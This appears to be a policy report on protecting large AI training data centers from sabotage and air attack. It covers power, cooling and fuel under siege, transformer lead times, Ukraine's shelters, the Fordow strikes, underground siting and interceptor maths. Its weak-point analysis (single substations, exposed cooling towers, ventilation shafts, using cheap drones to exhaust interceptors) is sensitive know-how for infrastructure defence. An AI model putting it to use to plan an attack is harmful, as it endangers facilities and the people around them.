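According to the IEA, by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and produce as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Fans can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so the newest AI racks use liquid cooling. Coolant absorbs heat as it flows through metal plates on top of the chips, transfers it to a separate water loop, and returns to the chips. Pumps send the warm water outdoors, where either a cooling tower evaporates some of it or a dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator.

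If coolant stops flowing at full load, the chips can reach their temperature limit within seconds or minutes. They then slow down or switch themselves off, so a cooling failure usually delays the owner's work but leaves most of the hardware intact. Operators normally install spare pumps and outdoor cooling units, and some keep a tank of cold water that lasts several minutes.

The plates, pumps and heat exchangers can sit behind thick walls, but the towers or dry coolers can't because they only work in moving air, which is also a large part of why sites are hard to bury. Owners can put barriers around this outdoor equipment, space it apart and install more than the site needs. With liquid cooling, outdoor air never has to touch the electronics, which is an advantage over the outside-air cooling at Yandex, where soot reportedly got into the servers.

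### A 1-gigawatt site cut off from the grid and water mains

Suppose a site that draws 1 gigawatt loses both its grid connection and its water supply. If it keeps running at full load, it turns a billion joules of electricity into heat every second. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so the cooling towers need about 417 kilograms of water per second, or 36,000 cubic meters a day. Some heat is lost by warming the air, which reduces this figure, but operators must also drain and replace some of the water to prevent mineral buildup, which raises it.

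The site uses 24 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in the same day. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter of fuel, so the generators burn 6 million liters. The last row of the table uses 100 days because Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes a training run of about that length.

| Time cut off | Diesel | Water for evaporation |
|---|---|---|
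| 1 day | 6 million liters | 36,000 cubic meters |
| 30 days | 180 million liters | 1.1 million cubic meters |
| 100 days | 600 million liters | 3.6 million cubic meters |

Storing enough water for the whole run would take a large but ordinary reservoir, 10 meters deep and covering 36 hectares (about 90 acres), and a site beside a large lake or river might not need one. Supplying enough diesel is much harder. At 30,000 liters per tank truck, the site would need 200 deliveries a day, or one about every seven minutes. A very large oil tank holding 50 million liters would last eight days. Stored diesel can therefore power a site of this size through an outage of hours or days, but a longer outage would require a steady supply from outside, which an attacker could also interrupt.

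The owner could make the fuel last longer by running fewer chips. At a quarter of full power, an eight-day supply of diesel would last about a month, but the training run would also slow to about a quarter of its normal speed. In a close race that might be little better than stopping, although it would keep the equipment working and the staff in place.

Dry cooling needs almost no water because the same liquid circulates in sealed pipes, but the site has to move an enormous amount of air. Warming a kilogram of air by one degree Celsius takes about 1,000 joules. If the air warms by 10 degrees as it passes through the coolers, carrying away 1 gigawatt of heat takes about 100,000 kilograms of air per second, or more than 80,000 cubic meters. The site therefore needs a very large area of outdoor fans and radiators.

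Dry cooling needs electricity for its fans, and on hot days the site may need refrigeration as well. If this raised the site's total demand by a tenth, a day of backup would take 6.6 million liters of diesel. The owner would have solved the problem of supplying water but would need slightly more diesel, which is harder to supply. Dry cooling may still be worthwhile for a site that expects attack, because dry coolers come as many similar units, and damage to some of them reduces the cooling without ending it. Newer chips that tolerate warmer coolant also help, because the outdoor air only has to be cooler than the liquid.

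### Lead times and on-site generation

How long an attack on its power supply would shut down a data center depends largely on whether the owner can find replacement equipment. In a 2025 industry survey, the IEA found that buyers waited up to four years for a large power transformer, and that average waits had almost doubled since 2021. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's 2026 report, gives two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. The consultancy Rystad Energy is more optimistic. Its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest, and the firm expects a good deal of new factory capacity to open in 2026.

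All of these waits are longer than a six-month lead over a rival, but they apply to new orders in an ordinary market. After an attack, an owner might have a spare, take a transformer from a less important site, or get the government to move its order to the front of the line. Harris and Harris acknowledge that special government authority could shorten the wait considerably. They also warn that China might quietly send the components it makes to its own projects first, while American buyers would see only lengthening delays. They offer no example of this happening.

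A stockpile of spare grid equipment would help most. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* proposes a strategic reserve of important grid equipment and priority access to transformers for the data centers that matter most to the economy and the military. With a compatible transformer in storage, the owner would only have to wait for transport and installation. The reserve would have to hold the right models because large transformers differ in voltage and design. An owner who expects attacks would want to keep the spares off-site.

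Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity, mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI says that American requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. The first stages of xAI's Colossus and Meta's Orion therefore ran on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power. Developers generally treat off-grid power as a stopgap until they can connect to the grid.

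On-site generation removes the dependence on distant lines and substations, but it requires more machinery. The IEA calculates that a data center relying on its own gas-fired power has to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses to run reliably as demand varies. Turbines are also scarce, since orders rose by 70 percent in 2025. Harris and Harris found that new gas plants of several hundred megawatts were taking five to seven years to complete. They thought builders could finish one in just over two years if the government resolved the permitting and supply problems.

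The site then depends on fuel. A 1-gigawatt gas plant that is 45 percent efficient burns roughly 5 million cubic meters of gas a day. Epoch AI notes that generation on this scale would require major infrastructure such as a large pipeline. Most of a pipeline is underground, so it is better protected than a power line, but a site with no stored gas loses power soon after the flow stops. To store weeks of supply, the owner would need tanks like those at a liquefied gas port. Some turbines can switch to diesel, but the site would again need millions of liters a day.

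The safest arrangement is a grid connection plus on-site generation, each able to carry the full load alone. Few builders have a commercial reason to pay for that. Colossus, for example, uses grid electricity when demand is low and its own generation at peak times. This helps the grid but doesn't mean either source could run the whole site by itself.

### The Metcalf shooting

The best-known physical attack on the American power grid shows how far spare capacity can limit the harm. Early on April 16, 2013, one or more people fired rifles into Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2013) records gunshot damage to ten of the eleven transformers in the highest-voltage yard. The shooting also damaged transformers and circuit breakers in a second yard. The utility switched off all eleven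 transformers in the first yard to prevent further harm and put its losses at $15.4 million.

No customers lost power, according to the same report, because operators could send electricity through other parts of the network and demand was low at that hour. The transformers could also be repaired. The equipment maker ABB says one of them was out of service for nearly four weeks, far less time than it takes to buy a new one. ABB sells grid security products, so it had no reason to play down the attack.

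When Metcalf was damaged, California's grid had many other substations to draw on, but a data center campus may depend on one or two. If its only substation lost ten of eleven transformers, the campus would stop, even if the surrounding towns kept their power. It would recover in weeks if the damage were like that at Metcalf, but a military explosive could easily destroy the transformers beyond repair.

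The Metcalf attack changed American policy. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) calls the attack a turning point and describes the physical security standard that followed. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability rules for the grid. Five years after the shooting, the Research Service still considered the work unfinished.

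### Ukraine's transformer shelters

The war in Ukraine has tested transformer protection much more severely. Russia began large-scale attacks on the country's power system in October 2022 and caused a nationwide blackout. That December, the Ukrainian government ordered standard designs for protective structures. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the outlet Business Censor, describes the three levels of protection that officials settled on in 2023.

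| Level | Construction | Intended to stop |
|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions (wire cages of stone) | Shrapnel |
| II | Concrete structure around a transformer | Attack drones |
| III | Large permanent structure | Direct hits by individual missiles |

A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so the government planned the concrete structures only for large transformers, which are the most valuable equipment and the hardest to replace. By October 2025, Ukraine had connected about 70 of these transformers inside Level II shelters. A parliamentary commission found only one recorded case in which a missile broke through a finished Level II shelter and destroyed the transformer. Russia destroyed several other transformers at sites with unfinished shelters. The commission's count deserves some weight because it also sharply criticized how officials had spent the money.

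Other claims of success come from the people responsible for the program. Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities* reported a statement by Denys Shmyhal, prime minister during much of the construction and later energy minister, that some shelters had withstood up to 20 drone hits. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of the grid operator Ukrenergo, said in Ukrinform's *Ukrenergo saves half of its substation equipment through passive protection* that protection had saved at least half of the objects in one series of attacks. Neither man said how many shells and drones missed, so nobody can calculate a survival rate from their statements.

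Ukrenergo built Level II shelters fairly cheaply, with contracts averaging up to 120 million hryvnias per transformer, a little under $3 million. A separate state agency paid about $5 million to $12 million, and the commission judged its prices to be three or four times the market rate. Shmyhal told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that one Patriot interceptor costs about as much as a shelter, and that stopping a ballistic missile takes two or three interceptors. This is a good argument for building shelters to protect against drones, but a weaker one for ballistic missiles, because Level II was never meant to survive a direct hit from one.

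Level III was a failure as of October 2025, when none of its sites was complete. The state agency had signed 22 contracts worth more than 98 billion hryvnias, or roughly $100 million each. Work stopped at most of the sites in 2024 because of the cost, and foreign donors didn't want to pay for so many before anyone had tested the design. Ukrenergo has since begun putting whole substations underground. Its chief executive told the Kyiv Independent (*Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*) that one was secure in a concrete bunker and a second was under way. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars each.

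These prices are small compared with the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI's figures for a 10-gigawatt project imply that buildings and servers cost about $24 billion per gigawatt. If a 1-gigawatt site had five large transformers, Level II shelters at Ukrenergo's price would cost $15 million, less than 0.1 percent of that. Even a $100 million Level III structure would add less than 0.5 percent. American construction would probably cost more, but money would not be the main obstacle. Time might be a bigger one. Even under regular bombardment, Ukraine needed about three years to shelter half of Ukrenergo's transformers, partly because officials kept changing the requirements. A company that included shelters in its original plans could avoid much of that delay.

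Ukraine also had many transformers to spare. Kudrytskyi said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025) that the country's 160 to 180 large transformers could carry two or three times the power it consumed, so the sheltered ones alone could meet all or nearly all demand. A data center that has five transformers and needs four has a much smaller margin.

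Meanwhile, by autumn 2025 Russia had shifted its focus to destroying individual energy facilities and was also hitting smaller substations, with far more drones than before. Power plants are especially hard to protect. Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads the state agency, told the news site Liga.net that enclosing a large thermal plant would take about five years and a structure like the one over the ruined Chornobyl reactor. The energy company DTEK has concentrated on fast repairs instead, and one of its executives said that air defense may be the only effective protection against missiles. The owner of an AI site that runs on its own gas turbines could likewise enclose its transformers in concrete but not the whole power plant.

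### Gladstone AI's claims about cheap attacks

The Gladstone AI report by Harris and Harris makes the most alarming published claims about American sites. In November 2024, they toured a data center housing a major cloud company's AI clusters with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One of the operators estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris concluded that $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months.

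The report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* leaves out details of the attack, the component and the site at its sources' request. TIME adds that the researchers learned of an earlier attack on a component of a similar data center, which would have closed the facility for months if it had succeeded. The article doesn't name the place or the attacker.

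Secrecy is reasonable here, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Despite the report's many interviews, its central claim rests on one operator's estimate of the cost and one manager's estimate of the repair time, both for the same site, and nobody tested the attack. The $20,000 figure appears to cover only the equipment. A foreign government would also have to pay for planning and for people on the ground, and it would risk American retaliation.

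The manager's estimate of the repair time is easier to believe. It fits the published lead times for large electrical equipment, and repairs at the AWS sites in the Gulf took even longer, though under wartime conditions. But at least some of the transformers damaged at Metcalf were back within weeks. The manager may have assumed ordinary purchasing, with no stockpile and no government help, so his estimate is best read as what could happen to an unprepared owner.

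Harris and Harris are also less pessimistic about this weakness than their report's headline numbers suggest. An operator told them that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack. An owner could have made those changes since 2024. Harris and Harris don't expect any site to become impenetrable, but they want enough security to force an attacker into an operation that the United States could trace, which would make the threat of retaliation credible. Defenders of MAIM would reply that a rival facing the loss of its security might risk retaliation anyway.

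No consistent rules have required owners to make such changes. Harris and Harris found that security requirements usually came from contracts with a data center's customers, and so reflected how much risk each company was willing to take. In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* reported that the federal government still had not designated the data center industry as critical infrastructure, and that no agency was responsible for studying new risks to it or leading the national response to an attack.

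## Underground sites, reinforced buildings and air defense

Most data centers already have guards, fences and cameras. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost told Jones that operators have long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives. They have added vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. Missile attack "has not been the top priority," he said. A government that expects a rival's air attack can add both active defense and passive protection, which helps a site survive a hit.

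### Protection above ground

Screens and nets are the cheapest passive measures. In a Scientific American article by Chris Stokel-Walker, Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, suggested putting screens around generators and ventilation equipment and hanging nets to hinder surveillance from the air. A net can also catch a small drone or set it off before it reaches the roof, but it does little against a large drone with a heavy warhead.

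Concealment works poorly for a large AI site because satellites can follow its construction and detect its heat. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the location of Stargate UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report, quotes the caption: "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Camouflage may still make it harder to tell the building that holds the chips from a warehouse. That helps against a drone that picks its target by camera, but not against one flying to fixed coordinates.

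Reinforced concrete is more useful, as Ukraine's transformer shelters showed. A computing hall is much wider than a transformer, so a roof of similar strength needs more columns and deeper foundations. Designers can include these in a new building, but an existing hall may not be strong enough to carry the weight. Murat Kantarcioglu, the Virginia Tech computer scientist, told Jones that adding protection to existing data centers would take significant time and effort.

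Builders can also divide a campus into separate halls with open ground and fire walls between them. One warhead then disables at most one hall, as long as the halls don't share a power supply or cooling plant. A training run that lost one of its ten halls would stop, but engineers could restart it from saved progress at about nine-tenths of its former speed.

| Measure | Helps against | Does not stop |
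|---|---|---|
| Fences, barriers and guards | Intruders, car bombs | Air attack |
| Nets and screens | Small drones, some surveillance | Large drones, missiles |
| Reinforced concrete | Fragments, nearby blasts, many attack drones | Direct hits by large missiles |
| Separate halls | Spreading fire, losing the site to one hit | An attack with a weapon for each hall |
| Burial under tens of meters of rock | Drones, most conventional missiles and bombs | The heaviest penetrating bombs |
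| Burial under 100 meters of rock or more | Probably any single conventional bomb | Some nuclear weapons |

Every underground site needs entrances, electricity and a way to release heat, and an attacker can target these. The table omits this problem.

### Mines and bunkers

Companies already keep computers underground, mostly to protect stored data. *De ce cumpără marile corporații buncăre nucleare*, a Romanian article based on Semafor's reporting, describes a data center that the storage company Iron Mountain runs in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. It holds financial, government and health records. Old mines are attractive because they are already excavated and the rock overhead stops most weapons.

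The same article describes bunkers built by the Kansas firm Survival Condo, which are about 60 meters deep and modeled on Cold War missile silos. Jonas Mureika, a physicist at Loyola Marymount University, said that a nuclear missile might damage such a bunker if it hit directly or landed within about a mile, but he thought the bunker would survive a more distant strike.

These sites are small because storing data takes little room. One server the size of two pizza boxes can hold tens of terabytes, enough for the weights of a large model. A bunker or a copy in another country can therefore protect a finished model fairly easily. Training the next model takes far more space and power, and according to the article, the largest data centers are too big to put underground.

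### How the United States attacked Fordow

Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain, is the best recent test of how well depth protects a site. The United States bombed it in June 2025. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025), the plant is believed to be about 300 feet (90 meters) underground.

American officers first saw evidence of the construction in 2009. According to Deseret News (2025), they realized the United States had no weapon that could adequately strike the site. Two specialists at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon office that studies buried targets, then spent 15 years examining it. During that time, the military developed and tested the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb designed to penetrate the ground before exploding.

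General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the attackers targeted two ventilation shafts. Iran had capped them with concrete a few days earlier. The first bombs broke the caps, and later ones fell down the open shafts and exploded deep underground. Good Morning America reported that the attackers dropped 12 bombs.

The rock may therefore have withstood the bombs. Aaron Lerner argues in Israel National News' *Last year's Bunker-Buster success may not be repeatable at Pickaxe Mountain* that they didn't have to pierce 80 to 90 meters of it, because the shafts offered a direct route. He notes that fans can push air through angled or bent passages, so a builder who expects such an attack doesn't need straight shafts. His article is an opinion piece, but it follows Caine's description of the strike.

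Fordow's depth protected it for years because the attacker had to develop a new weapon and study the plant in detail. A rival trying to stop an AI project would have much less time. It would also need a bomber that could reach the site, and a bomber attacking an American data center would have to cross a great deal of defended airspace. But a country that already has bunker-busting weapons can use them against another buried target if it has enough.

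### The dispute over the damage

Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, argues that doubt about the damage protects a buried site, because the attacker can't be sure what survived. Croucher cites the conflicting accounts of damage to Iran's nuclear program. President Trump declared Iran's main enrichment sites "completely and totally obliterated." Three days later, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback to the program at a few months, though CBS News reported that a senior official at the agency called the assessment preliminary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the setback was years, Trump said decades, and about a week later the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years.

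Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was more careful. He told CNN that Fordow showed clear signs of impact but that nobody could say how much damage there was underground, according to Dnevni avaz's *Agencija za atomsku energiju*. He said the underground halls at Natanz, another enrichment plant, had suffered badly because Israeli attacks cut off their electricity. Fordow had its own emergency power supply.

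In June 2026, a year after the strikes, IAEA inspectors still had no access to Iran's damaged nuclear sites, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the sites since June 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The agency still couldn't verify what had happened to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

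Sixteen months without visible repairs doesn't prove that the damage was severe. Iran may have expected further attacks or moved the work elsewhere, and from February 2026 it was at war. The early estimates were of how long Iran would need to recover if it tried, and nobody outside Iran knows whether it has tried where inspectors can't see.

A sudden loss of power can ruin a fast-spinning centrifuge, but a chip normally just stops. A buried data center could therefore survive an attack on its power supply with most of its equipment intact. It would also be easier to monitor afterward than a buried centrifuge plant. If a gigawatt site resumed work, it would again release a gigawatt of heat outdoors, so the attacker would have a fair idea of whether the strike had worked.

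### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has built a deeper complex near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain. Work began in 2020, after probable sabotage damaged a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. Croucher cites an estimate that the complex's halls are at least 100 meters down, while the GBU-57 bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 meters. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute judged that the United States would probably have to hit the same point repeatedly to reach such depths. They thought attackers could instead collapse the entrances, which would delay Iran until it dug them out.

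Iran has also been protecting tunnel entrances. Satellite images from August 2025 show thick concrete slabs and soil covering the entrances to an older complex near Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute also points out that an underground plant needs power, air, people and deliveries, and that each is a weakness.

As of late November 2026, the United States had not struck Pickaxe Mountain. Ben-Yishai (2026) says in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, new stocks of bunker-busting bombs and planning accurate to within meters. On November 26, Trump named it as the first target if strikes resumed, but said the United States had seen no real activity there (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes*, 2026). The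 site's apparent inactivity could explain the delay more than its depth does.

Nuclear weapons could reach deeper. Croucher cites a 2005 National Research Council study that found a 300-kiloton earth-penetrating weapon could severely damage granite tunnels about 150 meters down. No such weapon could go deep enough to contain its explosion, so it would spread radioactive fallout. If a state put its chips under 150 meters of rock, a rival might have to choose between attacking the site's connections and using a nuclear weapon, and very few governments would use one to delay a training run.

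### The cost and delay of building underground

Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, told Jones that a new underground data center in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the cost above ground. He estimated that it would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary one. Hall sells bunkers, so he has a reason to make them sound affordable. Most of his clients also want facilities smaller than a city block.

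If a 1-gigawatt AI site needs a million square feet of floor space, an underground building would cost $2 billion at Hall's prices, compared with $1 billion for an ordinary one. The Straits Times puts the price of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt at $30 billion, so the extra $1 billion is about 3 percent of that.

Building underground may cost more than that, judging by Russian figures. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* reports that underground data centers cost 30 to 40 percent more than conventional ones because they need special waterproofing, ventilation, fire suppression and evacuation systems. If everything at a 1-gigawatt site except the computing equipment cost $10 billion, burial would add $3 billion to $4 billion, or 10 to 13 percent of a $30 billion project. A government could pay that if it thought the project decisive.

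Converting an existing bunker is cheaper. Hall's lowest price was $45 million for a 54,000-square-foot bunker, or about $830 per square foot. But the site in this example would fill more than 18 bunkers that size, and the chips in a standard training run need to be close together.

Construction time is the harder problem. Suppose two countries start building at the same time, and one finishes above ground in two years while the other takes three and a half years to build underground. The second country loses 18 months, three times the length of a six-month lead. It could use surface sites in the meantime, but those would be open to attack when its rival had the most reason to strike.

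### Removing heat from a buried site

Hall's figures don't show that anyone could cool a gigawatt of chips underground. Cooling the site with air alone would take more than 80,000 cubic meters of air per second if the air warmed by 10 degrees Celsius. Moving that much air at 15 meters per second would require shafts with a total opening of more than 5,000 square meters, about three-quarters of a soccer field. Openings that large would undo much of the rock's protection.

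Water can carry heat in far less space than air. If it warms by 10 degrees, about 24 cubic meters per second can remove 1 gigawatt. At 3 meters per second, that flow fits in one pipe a little over 3 meters wide, with a second pipe for the return. The pipes can bend, so a bomb would have no straight path through them to the chips. Cables for a gigawatt of electricity can also run through ordinary tunnels.

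Moving the heat to the surface is therefore feasible, but the cooling towers or dry coolers there remain exposed. Storing cold water underground would help only briefly. An hour of cooling at full load takes about 43,000 cubic meters if the water warms by 20 degrees, and a day takes about a million. A site beside the sea or a large lake could release its heat into the water without towers. Nuclear power stations already do this on a larger scale. One that generates 1 gigawatt of electricity has to release about 2 gigawatts of heat. The owner would still have to protect the pumps and intakes. Few places have both deep rock and enough cold water.

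Burial mainly protects the chips, which are the most expensive part of the site and may be the slowest to replace. An attack on the surface equipment could still stop the work for weeks or months. Hendrycks and Khoja were right that a frontier data center is hard to put underground, but even partial protection could be worthwhile for a state worried about losing its chips permanently.

### How many weapons get through

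Active defense includes missiles that destroy other missiles, guns, interceptor drones, and jammers that block a drone's navigation or radio link. No system stops everything. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how many weapons reach the target. Suppose *N* weapons arrive, the defenders take *k* shots at each, and every shot has an independent probability *p* of success. On average, the number that get through is:

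*N*(1 − *p*)^*k*

If 100 weapons attack and each defensive shot has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target, an average of 10 weapons get through when defenders fire once at each, and an average of 1 gets through when they fire twice. Even with two shots at each weapon, the chance that none gets through is about 37 percent.

If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, firing two at each of 100 incoming weapons takes 200 interceptors. Defenders who have time to see whether the first shot worked need only about 110, because they fire again only at the 10 or so weapons that survive. If they have only 60 interceptors, they stop 54 weapons on average and 46 get through, however accurate their radar is. An attacker can exploit this by sending cheap drones first to use up the interceptors.

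The formula also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In practice, several interceptors may depend on the same radar, power supply or crew. If there is a 5 percent chance that a shared radar fails and all 100 weapons get through, the average number that get through with two shots at each weapon rises from 1 to about 6. A second, separate radar might fix this, but more interceptors that use the same radar won't.

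Active protection, such as interceptors, works well with passive protection, such as concrete roofs. If 10 drones get past the interceptors and concrete roofs stop 8 of them, 2 do serious damage. If those 2 hit different halls on a 10-hall campus, they put a fifth of it out of action. Several imperfect layers can therefore protect a site well, provided that no single method of attack can defeat them all.

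Shot for shot, defending costs more than attacking. A Patriot interceptor costs a little under $3 million. If attack drones cost $50,000 each, a raid of 100 drones costs $5 million, and stopping it with 110 Patriot interceptors costs over $300 million. Defenders would normally use cheaper weapons against drones and save the Patriots for missiles. Even so, $300 million is about 1 percent of the value of a $30 billion site, so the defender would be right to spend it. The greater danger is that repeated raids use up interceptors faster than factories can make them.

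### Interception in the Gulf and Ukraine

The UAE published unusually detailed counts of the Iranian attacks. The first row of this table comes from The Media Line's *UAE Tallies 189 Ballistic Missiles and 941 Drones Since Iran’s Retaliation Began*, and the last row from The Filipino Times' *UAE destroys 12 ballistic missiles, intercepts 17 drones; injuries rise to 117* (2026). The middle row is the difference between them.

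| Period in 2026 | Drones detected | Intercepted | Landed in the UAE | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of attacks to March 4 | 941 | 876 | 65 | 93% |
| March 5 to 9 | 499 | 483 | 16 | 97% |
| Total to March 9 | 1,440 | 1,359 | 81 | 94% |

The results against ballistic missiles were better still. By March 9, the UAE had detected 253, of which 233 were destroyed, 18 fell into the sea and 2 landed in the country. These figures come from the defense ministry, which had reason to reassure the public. They also cover the whole country, so they don't measure the risk to any one building.

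Air defenses with a 93 percent success rate did not protect two AWS data centers in the UAE. Drones struck them in the first days of the attacks, when only a few dozen had landed anywhere in the country. The attacker needed only a handful of successes out of hundreds of attempts, because the buildings had little protection against drones that got through.

Interception can also cause damage. A UAE military spokesman said falling debris caused most of the damage and injuries, according to Fakti.bg's *UAE registers 186 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles fired at country*. Debris could break a cooling unit or start a fire on a roof, so defenders should try to stop weapons well before they are overhead. The buildings below also need ordinary reinforcement.

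The spokesman said the UAE had enough ammunition for an extended period but gave no numbers. By March 29, its air defenses had dealt with 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026). If the UAE fired two interceptors at each ballistic missile, and each interceptor cost as much as a Patriot, it would have used more than 800 interceptors, worth roughly $2.4 billion, in a month.

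The clearest figure from Ukraine is Denys Shmyhal's estimate that stopping a ballistic missile takes two or three interceptors. He didn't say how often that succeeds. If it stops nine missiles in ten, the formula implies that each interceptor works about 68 percent of the time when two are fired and about 54 percent when three are fired. Planners who expect ballistic missiles would need to use these lower rates rather than the 90 percent in the simpler example.

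Governments can't give every building this level of defense. Jesse Marks, whom Jones cites, argues that data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. He thinks the practical question is whether governments will defend data centers too or leave them out as commercial property. Data centers near sites that are already defended would be the easiest to add, but they could also be closer to military targets.

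### Drones launched nearby and American law

Distance protects American and Chinese data centers from most of the drones used in 2026, unless an attacker launches them from nearby. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used drones hidden in trucks to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia. War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025) warned that data centers could face a similar attack. The drones would be small, so concrete and screens would provide considerable protection. But defenders might have only minutes of warning, and air defenses that monitor a country's borders would not detect drones launched inside it.

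At most American sites, nobody on hand could lawfully shoot down a drone. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so destroying one is usually a crime, and it also bars private companies from using jammers. Congress has made exceptions for parts of the Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments, at particular places or for particular missions. In December 2025 it extended some of these powers to trained state and local police, but data center owners and their private guards still have none of them.

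Owners can still watch for drones with cameras and radar and call the authorities, who may arrive too late. Stokel-Walker reports that some newer drones don't transmit radio control signals, so a radio sensor may miss them and a jammer may have no link to break. A government could close the legal gap by changing the law or by stationing an authorized team at the most important sites. In an open war the president could order the military to defend them, so the gap matters most for covert sabotage in peacetime, which is how proponents of MAIM expect the contest to begin.

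### The UAE's revised campus

The largest known attempt to redesign an AI site to make it less vulnerable to air attack is in the UAE. The original plan was a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials began reviewing the plan soon after the Iranian attacks started. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

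The builders expect to continue with the first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. The other 4 gigawatts are more likely to move. Officials are considering building underground and may put facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The revised design also includes interceptors and jammers, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

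Reuters couldn't determine how close the government was to approving a new plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. Stan (2026) stresses the same uncertainty in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

### Russia's guidelines

In October, after the strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* describes three categories of site. The first covers sites whose loss would disrupt government functions for at least an hour, and the ministry wants new ones built underground or in bunkers. The second covers sites that support important regional or industrial systems, and the third ordinary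 corporate data centers. For existing sites, the ministry recommends making them less visible from the air and adding layers of defense around them, including reinforced structures and electronic warfare equipment.

The ministry sorts sites by how quickly people would notice an outage. A computer that only trains AI models doesn't provide a service people use from hour to hour, so it would probably fall into the corporate category, even if the country's AI program depended on it. The scheme is better suited to protecting banks and tax offices than to protecting a frontier training run.

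Moving Russian data centers underground will take years. Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital minister, has urged companies to build underground instead of moving their data abroad, but UA.News reports that experts expect only 5 to 10 underground data centers by 2031, each of 5 to 10 megawatts. Together they would have a capacity of at most 100 megawatts, a tenth of Stargate UAE's first phase. The governor of Kemerovo, a Siberian mining region, suggested using old quarries, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. A quarry would shield a site from some low-flying weapons but leave it exposed from above.

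Operators have started with cheaper measures, such as anti-drone nets, according to The Insider, which also reports that companies expect the full set of recommendations to raise their prices by as much as 10 percent. Suppose protection adds 10 percent to the cost of a site, and a successful attack would destroy 90 percent of its value. If the protection always worked, it would pay for itself once the chance of such an attack exceeded about 11 percent. The real threshold is higher because protection sometimes fails, but for a Russian operator after October it is probably still clearly worth buying.

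The two countries' measures were at very different stages in late 2026:

| Country | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | First 1-gigawatt phase | Under construction; changes against air attack expected |
| UAE | Spreading the remaining 4 gigawatts | Likely, but no approved plan is public |
| UAE | Interceptors and jammers | Part of the revised design |
| UAE | Underground and mountain sites | Under consideration |
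| Russia | Anti-drone nets | Installation has begun |
| Russia | Burying new strategic sites | Recommended by the ministry |
| Russia | Data centers in old quarries | Proposed by one governor |

Neither country is known to have started building an underground site for frontier training. The UAE's mountain proposal is for sensitive data, and the sites that experts expect in Russia are far too small. In the near term, the largest AI projects are more likely to divide their computing among several places and defend each of them above ground, as the UAE appears to favor.

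## Spreading a training run over many sites

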